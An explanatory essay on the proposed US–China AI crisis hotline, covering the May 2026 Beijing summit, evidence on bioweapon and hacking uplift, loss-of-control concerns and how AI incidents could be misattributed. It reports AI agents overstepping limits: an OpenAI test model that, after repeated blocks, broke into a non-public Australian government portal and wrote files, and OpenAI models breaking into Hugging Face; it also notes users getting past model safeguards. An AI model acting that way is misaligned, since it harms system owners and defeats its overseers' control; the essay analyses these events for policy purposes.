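# The case for a US–China AI crisis hotline, made before the May 2026 Beijing summit

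## What the May 2026 report said

A US–China AI crisis hotline is a proposed direct line between the US and Chinese governments for emergencies involving artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters fear that one government will mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack by the other, or that both will lose time while a shared danger spreads. The idea had come up in high-level talks by 2023. It drew wide press attention in May 2026, when President Donald Trump flew to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

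A short report by the French news agency AFP, published the week of the Beijing summit, summarizes much of the public case for a hotline. Newspapers carried it on 13 and 14 May, including The Standard in Hong Kong and Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey, under the headline *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

### The summit and its agenda

Trump and Xi were to meet on Thursday 14 and Friday 15 May. Trump had not visited China since 2017, and they had last met in October 2025 in South Korea, where they paused a trade war. Hunnicutt and Bose (2026), in *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade and AI*, reported from a briefing by US officials that the agenda included Iran, Taiwan, nuclear weapons, a deal on critical minerals, and AI, which was among the harder subjects.

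Trump and Xi had not discussed AI risk with each other before, but their governments had. *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by News Times, recounts the earlier attempt. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss the risks, and officials met in Geneva about six months later, but the further meetings they had planned never happened. In late 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, must control any use of nuclear weapons.

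The subject came up again because of Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that alarm over Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions before the trip about reviving talks on an emergency channel. China had its own reason for alarm because Anthropic had refused it access to the model, as Semafor noted.

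The idea of a hotline was already public when AFP wrote its report. A week before the summit, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were weighing official AI talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading on the American side. Reuters repeated the story in *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* but could not verify it. The Decoder's summary of the Journal story, *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, adds that an AI hotline was also under discussion.

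It is harder to say how firmly Washington wanted a channel. At the officials' briefing on Sunday 10 May, an official told reporters that the leaders' meeting was a chance to open a conversation and "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Hunnicutt and Bose give nearly the same wording. The Los Angeles Times printed what looks like the same remark without "see if", which turns a question into a recommendation. Two of the three outlets have the more cautious wording. If they are right, the United States was going to Beijing to explore a channel, with its form still open.

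### The terms

A hotline is a direct line between two governments that both keep ready for use in a crisis. It does not limit what either side may build, unlike most of what people mean by "guardrails", a loose term that officials and analysts use for any limit or safety measure on AI, from a company's own tests to an international agreement. When AFP quotes someone calling for guardrails, that person is not necessarily calling for a hotline.

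A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as Mythos was in May 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or deliberate use. It becomes an AI crisis when it puts two governments at risk of confrontation or needs an urgent response from both.

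"Loss of control" is the hardest of these terms to define. Here it means a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, separate from malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Chinese and American experts drew up a glossary in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, but found no consensus on this term, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times.

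That dialogue is an example of Track 2 diplomacy, in which experts hold unofficial talks without government participation. Track 1 talks are between governments. In Track 1.5, a hybrid of the two, officials join the experts in a private capacity. One example, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019. Unofficial talks are not binding, but specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) say they let people try out ideas that officials cannot yet voice, and work best when someone carries the results back to government.

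### Four analysts and some unnamed experts

AFP opened by reporting that, according to analysts, fears that AI could help people design bioweapons or hack into national infrastructure are "mutual concerns" for Xi and Trump. It then said that unnamed "policy experts" had stressed that the two countries should discuss ways to limit these dangers, such as "a hotline for de-escalation when an AI crisis hits". The four analysts whom AFP named appear after this.

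The report relies mostly on Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong who has written a book on China's national AI strategy, according to WGI.World's *Jinghan (Michael) Zeng*. Zeng told AFP that there is "a kind of shared concern" about where the AI arms race is heading and about an "out of control" scenario. He also thought that Xi and Trump could "commit to some rhetorical signal" in Beijing, on which later cooperation might build. This was a modest expectation, and others shared it that week. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the New York Times that the most useful result would be a signal that cooperation on AI was politically acceptable.

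The two newspapers quoted Zeng differently. In The Standard, he describes a shared concern about where the race is going and "if it could" lead out of control. Hürriyet Daily News omits the "if", which turns the question into a forecast. More importantly, both papers quote him on an "understanding from both sides", but only Hürriyet Daily News includes the words "on the need for AI guardrails" in the quotation. In The Standard, those words are the reporter's paraphrase. The Standard's text keeps AFP's credit and subheadings and is probably closer to what the agency sent out. If so, the article's plainest statement that both governments see a need for guardrails is AFP's interpretation of a vaguer remark. It is also unclear whether Zeng meant that an AI system could go out of control, with its operators unable to stop it, or that the race itself could.

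Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, raised the danger of a non-state actor (a person or group not acting for a government) using an AI model to develop a biological weapon. He wrote that this could be catastrophic for both countries and that dealing with such risks will take cooperation in the long run. AFP also reported his caution that China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety "is low".

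AFP took these lines from McGuire's article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* and did not interview him. In the article, the doubt comes first, and the sentence about cooperation is a concession before his main argument, that Washington should pair a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict Chinese buyers' access to advanced AI chips. AFP reversed the order, which makes McGuire appear to favour cooperation with a reservation. He also mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their Hotline Agreement in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but he uses the case to explain why Chinese leaders, who never went through such a scare, are reluctant to negotiate. He does not propose a similar hotline for AI.

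Chen Liang, the founder of Strategic Times Consulting, told AFP that he expected no "dramatic breakthroughs". He thought the visit would deserve attention if the leaders could set aside their most sensitive disputes and establish "rule-based tracks" for cooperation, though competition in fields like AI chips would stay stiff. Two US officials similarly thought substantive commitments were unlikely, according to a Reuters report of 13 May published in The Business Times as *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. The Hürriyet Daily News headline attributes to "experts" the view that rivalry overshadows the push for guardrails. No analyst in the article puts it that way, though Chen's remark on chips comes closest.

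The last of the four, Grace Shao, writes *AI Proem*, a newsletter on Chinese AI. She argued that talent, capital and supply chains tie the two countries' AI industries together so closely that full separation is unrealistic in the near term, and that everyone therefore gains if the two powers agree on "sensible guardrails". The reasons AFP quotes from her concern productivity and growth over the next decade, not accidents or emergencies.

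### What the quotations support

AFP's article is good evidence that informed observers in Hong Kong, Washington and elsewhere thought some cooperation on AI was possible and desirable. It is much weaker evidence for its first sentence, because it quoted neither leader on AI. The "mutual concerns" of Xi and Trump are the analysts' interpretation, and both men had said little on the subject in public. Reuters reported only one remark by Trump on AI before the trip, that he would remind Xi the United States was ahead.

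There is better testimony about Xi, though it comes from an American, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed in private to grasp that AI called for some form of cooperation. He said they felt far less urgency about it than the Americans did, but that their urgency had since grown. On the American side, Hunnicutt and Bose report that Trump's aides were increasingly concerned about advanced models under development in China. This fear is real and could be a reason to want a channel, but the phrase "mutual concerns" blurs the difference between fearing the other side's AI and sharing a fear with the other side.

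The hotline has even less support in AFP's text. None of the four named analysts proposes one there. Read strictly, even the unnamed experts are calling for discussions, and the hotline is an example of what the governments might discuss.

The anonymous attribution did have a basis, though, because people were making the proposal under their own names in the same week. The Reuters report in The Business Times quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, who suggested a no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called for "a standing channel for AI-related incidents" in national security settings, in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Participants in Track 2 talks told the New York Times that those meetings had produced many suggestions,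 including an emergency hotline.

A hotline was not every expert's first choice. Scott Singer, who runs Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, welcomed AI on the agenda in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) and urged the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. His article does not mention a hotline.

### The case in four premises

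Neither AFP nor any of its analysts sets out the argument for a hotline step by step. The version below is reconstructed from what they do say and adds the missing steps needed to reach the conclusion.

1. Both governments face the same serious AI dangers, and know it.
2. An AI incident could mislead the two governments, or spread, before either understands it.
3. A direct line would reduce that harm.
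4. The rivalry leaves room for one.

The first premise is that both countries are exposed to the danger and that both governments recognise it. One claim can be true without the other. McGuire's example of a biological weapon supports the claim about exposure, since a pathogen would not stop at a border. For the claim about recognition, AFP cites only Zeng's impression. A hotline needs both to be true, because each government must think the other's call is worth answering.

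AFP expresses the second premise through the word "de-escalation", a remedy that does not quite fit its examples. If terrorists used an AI model to make a pathogen, Washington and Beijing would need to warn each other and share what they knew, but there might be no confrontation between them to de-escalate. The word fits only when one government suspects the other. Jensen and Atalan describe how that could happen if a model produced a false assessment of an adversary's intent, or if a third party misused an autonomous cyber tool. In such a case, they write, leaders need some way to find out whether a signal reflects "official policy, machine error, or malicious manipulation". Their concern is misattribution, which means blaming an event on the wrong actor or taking an accident for a deliberate act. A hotline might serve for both warning and clarification, but each would need different messages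 and perhaps different people on the line.

AFP assumes the third premise, that a hotline would help once in place, without offering any support for it. The Reuters report of the same week gives a reason to check this, because US officials have complained that China often does not answer the existing military hotline.

AFP gives the fourth premise the most space, nearly all of it on the difficulties. It lists the US ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese firms, the White House's accusation that Chinese firms copy US models by distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger one), and Beijing's decision to block Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus. It also cites the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, as proof that the rivals can agree on a narrow issue, and Chen Liang's hope that they might set their worst disputes aside.

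Taken at their word, AFP's experts wanted the two governments to talk about measures like a hotline, which is justified if the four premises are plausible. Building the line, staffing it and relying on it in an emergency would be justified only if all four were true.

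## Which AI dangers the two countries share

AFP's analysts used the word "shared" in three senses. Both countries may be vulnerable to a danger, both governments may recognise it, and both may gain by acting on it together. The case for a hotline needs all three, but two vulnerable countries may not both recognise the danger, and even if they do, they may not gain by acting together.

A country can be vulnerable to a threat its government has not considered. In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from network to network), against Ukraine. The worm spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies. According to *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms* (Fei, 2026), it hit at least 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and did over $10 billion of damage. Moscow may have foreseen the harm to Russia and taken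 the risk, but it more likely did not see how exposed the country was to its own weapon.

Two governments can also recognise the same danger and still have little reason to act on it together. Washington and Beijing both know that AI can help hackers break into a bank or a power grid, but each wants to keep its own hacking tools even though it fears the other's. Axios reported in May that both were testing frontier models for offensive hacking, potentially against each other, and that the National Security Agency, which runs much of US electronic espionage, was already trying out Mythos.

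### Bioweapons

The usual fear is that a model could help someone with little training make a pathogen. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model improves a person's chance of success, usually compared with people who have only the internet. So far, uplift has depended a good deal on whether the work is done at a screen or in a laboratory.

The largest public laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 (77 people). The models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together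 model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers therefore pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate handicap and more than a doubling. A modest benefit would also fit their finding that AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but the estimate makes a large benefit unlikely, at least from the models available that summer.

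The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The sample was small. Ten people with no science background alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 with scientific training and programming skills worked under only one condition. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards.

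The ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying scores. One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on it and novices with AI 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, so the novices got much less out of the models than they could have.

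The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a similar finding about planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for an internet-only group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim because odds are not probabilities. If half of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 82%, which is less than double. Transformer also reports an internal UK AISI finding that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This seems to conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues, but the novices' success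 shows uplift only if similar people without AI did worse.

One possible explanation for why good performance on paper did not carry over to the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the feel for practical work that people acquire only by doing it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, offers another. The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. On one task, only 29 of the 77 AI users went into the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The reanalysis does not prove that a new trial would find large uplift, but it means the 2025 result is no reassurance about the models people use now. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also concludes that uplift may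 be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

All of these studies concern novices, who may be the wrong people to watch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the users were scientists and that Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate, because work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

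Both countries are vulnerable to AI misuse, though the size of the added risk is uncertain. Models and pathogens both cross borders easily. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than US models did. A terrorist in either country could use the model to help carry out an attack that harms people in both.

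### Hacking of infrastructure

The evidence on hacking changed abruptly on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that helped put AI on the summit's agenda. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Exploiting a flaw means building a working method of attack, which is a separate skill from finding the flaw, and an attacker needs both.

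Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave a few major technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before outsiders had a comparable one. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as a way to reduce the risks of broad access.

The British government's testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model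 was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected organisations.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, involved an attack on industrial control systems and was the closest test to AFP's "national infrastructure". Mythos failed it at first, getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer version completed it and became the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

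Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review published in June, separates the two skills. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so the jump in that skill looks real.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, that earlier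 models had been good at it too, and that much of the gain may lie in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported, a month after the announcement, that some security professionals thought the alarm had gone too far. One trial gives them some support. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of the participants use AI. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants, though the estimates were generally not statistically significant. But the trial ended in January 2026 and used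 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which predate Mythos. It also tested people using an AI assistant, whereas the British tests measured a model working by itself.

The restriction on Mythos could only delay the spread of its capabilities. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about AI-driven threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer confine such capabilities to well-meaning users.

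Both countries are vulnerable here, though not equally. The companies in Glasswing could repair their software early. Anthropic had refused Beijing access, and China, which was running many of the same operating systems and browsers, had to wait for the repairs. An attack on one country would also affect the other. The Tech Policy Press article cites an estimate that an attack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic.

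### Loss of control

Evidence about loss of control is thinner, because for a long time it came mainly from tests of individual skills a model would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, where a model copies itself onto other computers. In UK AISI's simplified tests, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Since then, AI agents from OpenAI have broken into outside systems.

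Chinese leaders have been fairly direct about this danger. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control", and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (quoted in Xiao, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), 2026). In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking inside Xi's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). In November an essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival.

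These texts express different fears, including that an AI system will ignore its operators and that the Party will lose its hold on the country. An AI model that did exactly what its users wanted could still weaken the Party's hold enough for it to lose control. Americans who read the spy chief's article as proof of a common fear should allow for this difference.

It is harder to find a serving US official who says publicly that an AI system might escape control. The Los Angeles Times reports that frontier models had "spooked" parts of the administration, which over the summer came to support a loose federal framework for their release. Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, but Xiao says they stress cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. The Americans who argued the point in China shortly before the Beijing summit went as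 private researchers. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went to make "the American case" on loss of control, which they rank among the most consequential risks of the time.

Trump himself has given such fears little weight in public. In September, after an AI researcher's warning had set off a national debate, he repeatedly rejected calls to slow development, arguing that regulation would give up ground to China. His tone was softer by November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News, in remarks carried by Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position". He may worry more than this suggests, but on the public record the Chinese side has stated the danger more plainly.

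### What each government says about misuse

The two governments sound more alike on misuse. Just before the Beijing summit, People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and listed them with climate change as a challenge the two countries share, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Around the same time, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July was more specific, calling for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks.

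Bessent described the American purpose in nearly the same terms, saying after the May summit that talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Insurance Journal reported that officials in several countries had already met banks to assess the risk from Mythos, and that by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models.

The two governments' actions are better evidence than statements like these, which show what a government wants others to hear. The Trump administration changed course after denouncing AI regulation for more than a year, and China already has a process for vetting advanced models before release. Neither government would burden its own companies this way if it thought the dangers were imaginary.

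Each country tends to locate the danger in the other. Trump said in November that "China has no guardrails," though the Khaleej Times report points out that Beijing has complex rules on the use of AI and that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities. When the American debate over AI safety flared up in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", four months after the ministry had announced that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI.

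Chinese scholars go well beyond the official texts. Concordia AI's newsletter collects the views of several who wrote around the time of the summit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the two countries to jointly assess terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that they exchange reports on safety incidents, provided China was not bound by rules written by Washington. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the risks were growing. Concordia AI cautions that these views shape the domestic debate but do not reflect government policy. By late August, Beijing had still not published an agenda for the dialogue, as Xiao, also a Tsinghua scholar, noted with some regret.

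### Misuse by outsiders and use by states

This evidence supports a common interest in stopping criminals and terrorists. The objection is that governments can use the same capabilities against each other, and have no common interest in preventing that. McGuire agrees that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, but he warns that the Chinese state's own use of AI for hacking, spying and military operations may soon become the greatest danger to the United States and its allies. For example, in November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A Chinese analyst could make the same argument about the United States, citing the National Security Agency's tests of Mythos.

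The shared dangers include bioweapons. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that perceptions may drive the risk of bioweapons more than capabilities do. If Washington seeks supremacy in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may suspect that the United States would want such a weapon, despite its reassurances. Leaders generally assume the worst of a rival, and suspicion in one field spreads to others.

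The reply is that the two governments can agree on the first problem and leave the second alone. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Yang (2026) makes a similar point in the title *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, since a pathogen, unlike a missile, has no owner and threatens everyone it can reach.

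An agreement aimed only at outsiders would work best for biology. Both countries have joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, so neither would have to give up anything it openly seeks. Hacking is harder to cover, because spies and criminals can use the same model and the same flaw. A promise to keep powerful models from criminals would also affect the two countries unequally, because it would most restrict models that anyone can download, which are a Chinese strength. Cai warned in May against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models.

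The common interest may, however, extend to some state actions. Fei proposes that the two countries limit the use of AI-enabled worms, which could change their methods of attack as they spread, against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. This would bind governments as well as criminals. The proposal is appealing because nobody can aim such a weapon reliably, as Russia found with NotPetya, and a government loses little by giving up a weapon that is likely to harm its own country.

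A hotline would require less than any of these agreements. Neither government would have to give up a model or stop spying to warn the other about a terrorist plot or a computer worm spreading out of control. Their shared interest in such warnings is strongest for misuse by outsiders, the danger on which their statements agree most closely.

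## How an AI incident could be mistaken for an attack

The case for a hotline assumes that an AI incident could lead a government to blame the wrong party. How likely that is depends on what caused the incident and who learns the cause first. A warning helps only if the government receiving it does not already blame the sender.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

An AI crisis can start in three ways. A government may deliberately use an AI system against the other country. A non-state actor, such as a criminal gang, may misuse one. Or an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, often online, may do harm by acting in ways its operators did not intend.

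In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced that an AI agent had broken into a government website. A journalist asked him whether the AI had started this itself or whether there was "a state actor behind this or someone else" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Albanese could name the source because the American company OpenAI had told his government that the agent was its own. Without that message, Australian investigators would have had to identify the source from traces on the network, if they noticed any.

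Those traces can look much the same whatever the cause. The victim finds unfamiliar activity, copied or altered files, or a service that has stopped working. But the cause affects how much people in the country of origin know, and how soon they know it.

A government that orders an operation knows about it in advance and has strong reason to deny it. When a gang or a terrorist group misuses a model, the government of the country that produced the model may know nothing. If the group used the model through a company's service, the company may find signs of this in its records within hours, or it may never find them. If the group downloaded the model, the company has no such records, and the government may first hear of the attack from the victim. With a runaway agent, the developer should have the best evidence, including the task it gave the agent and a log of what the agent did. But someone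 has to read the log, and the government may learn nothing until the developer contacts it.

An innocent government may therefore have nothing useful to say in the first hours, when a guilty one can already issue a firm denial.

### Why AI makes misattribution likelier

Misattribution predates AI, because hackers have long routed attacks through other people's computers. AI adds to the problem. An investigator may trace an intrusion to a model made in the other country, or to servers there, without learning who used them.

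In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. A Chinese open-source model then helped with the defence, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. An investigator who relied on the software's country of origin would have linked both countries to the incident, although it was an accident and neither government took part.

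Hugging Face did not know who had broken in until OpenAI said so, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. The article also quotes Stella Biderman, head of the nonprofit EleutherAI, who thought people would have called the break-in "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese. Biderman's guess about how Americans would react is plausible, and Chinese officials might well react the same way to a break-in by an American model.

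AI agents also act faster than officials can confer. In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in the long-running Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals for addressing this problem. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson pointed out that the system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control.

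Automated defences could make this worse. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before officials on either side have established what happened. Jiang wants a military hotline for such moments. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, one government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Early on, a government may only know enough to say that it is still investigating.

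Investigators also lose a clue to who is responsible when an intruder uses software that anyone can download. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to automate the stages of a computer intrusion. In some cases, intruders using it had gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thought the true number of installations was probably higher.

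In December, US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against systems connected to several agencies, including the FBI. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI's alert had not connected the tool to those breaches or named China, and that the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation. Microsoft had separately caught a China-aligned group using ARTEX, but that does not establish that the same group was responsible. The officials may have other evidence and may well be right, but the use of ARTEX alone would not show it, because so many people have the tool. Its wide availability would also make it a very good choice for a government that wanted to hide its involvement.

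A company that runs the model on its own computers should at least be able to settle the question from its records. In 2026 OpenAI had such records but was slow to examine them.

### OpenAI's agents in Australia

The Australian case began in June, when OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to the company's statement, much of which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. On 18 June, after being blocked repeatedly, the model got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, where it read internal files and wrote some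 of its own. Neither the company nor the government has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover this, and did so only because of the Hugging Face break-in. The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that the break-in had itself gone undetected for about a week. OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and began to review its earlier tests. By OpenAI's account, the review found the Australian activity in mid-August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 11 August. OpenAI also found activity at three other Australian bodies that handle crime or health statistics, but judged one case too minor to require disclosure because the material seemed to be public.

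The company then waited about another month before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. It used a public address whose inbox staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The responsible minister heard at the end of that week, and Albanese heard over the weekend. He told the public on 24 September, 98 days after the breach.

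Most of the delay came before any government knew about the breach. If TechRadar's date is right, it went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then kept it to itself for another 30. The prime minister learned of it nine or ten days after the message reached the inbox. A hotline between two capitals could not have shortened the first 84 days, because the American government could not have warned anyone until it heard from OpenAI.

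OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had held back its preliminary findings because it wanted to give the Australians a full account, and it conceded that it should have shared them sooner. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff at once.

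Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, quotes him as saying he had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support laws requiring such notification.

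Officials would probably want a full account of an incident before calling a rival government, because they might have to correct a partial account later, and the rival could take the correction for a lie. But while they wait, the rival has to guess what happened.

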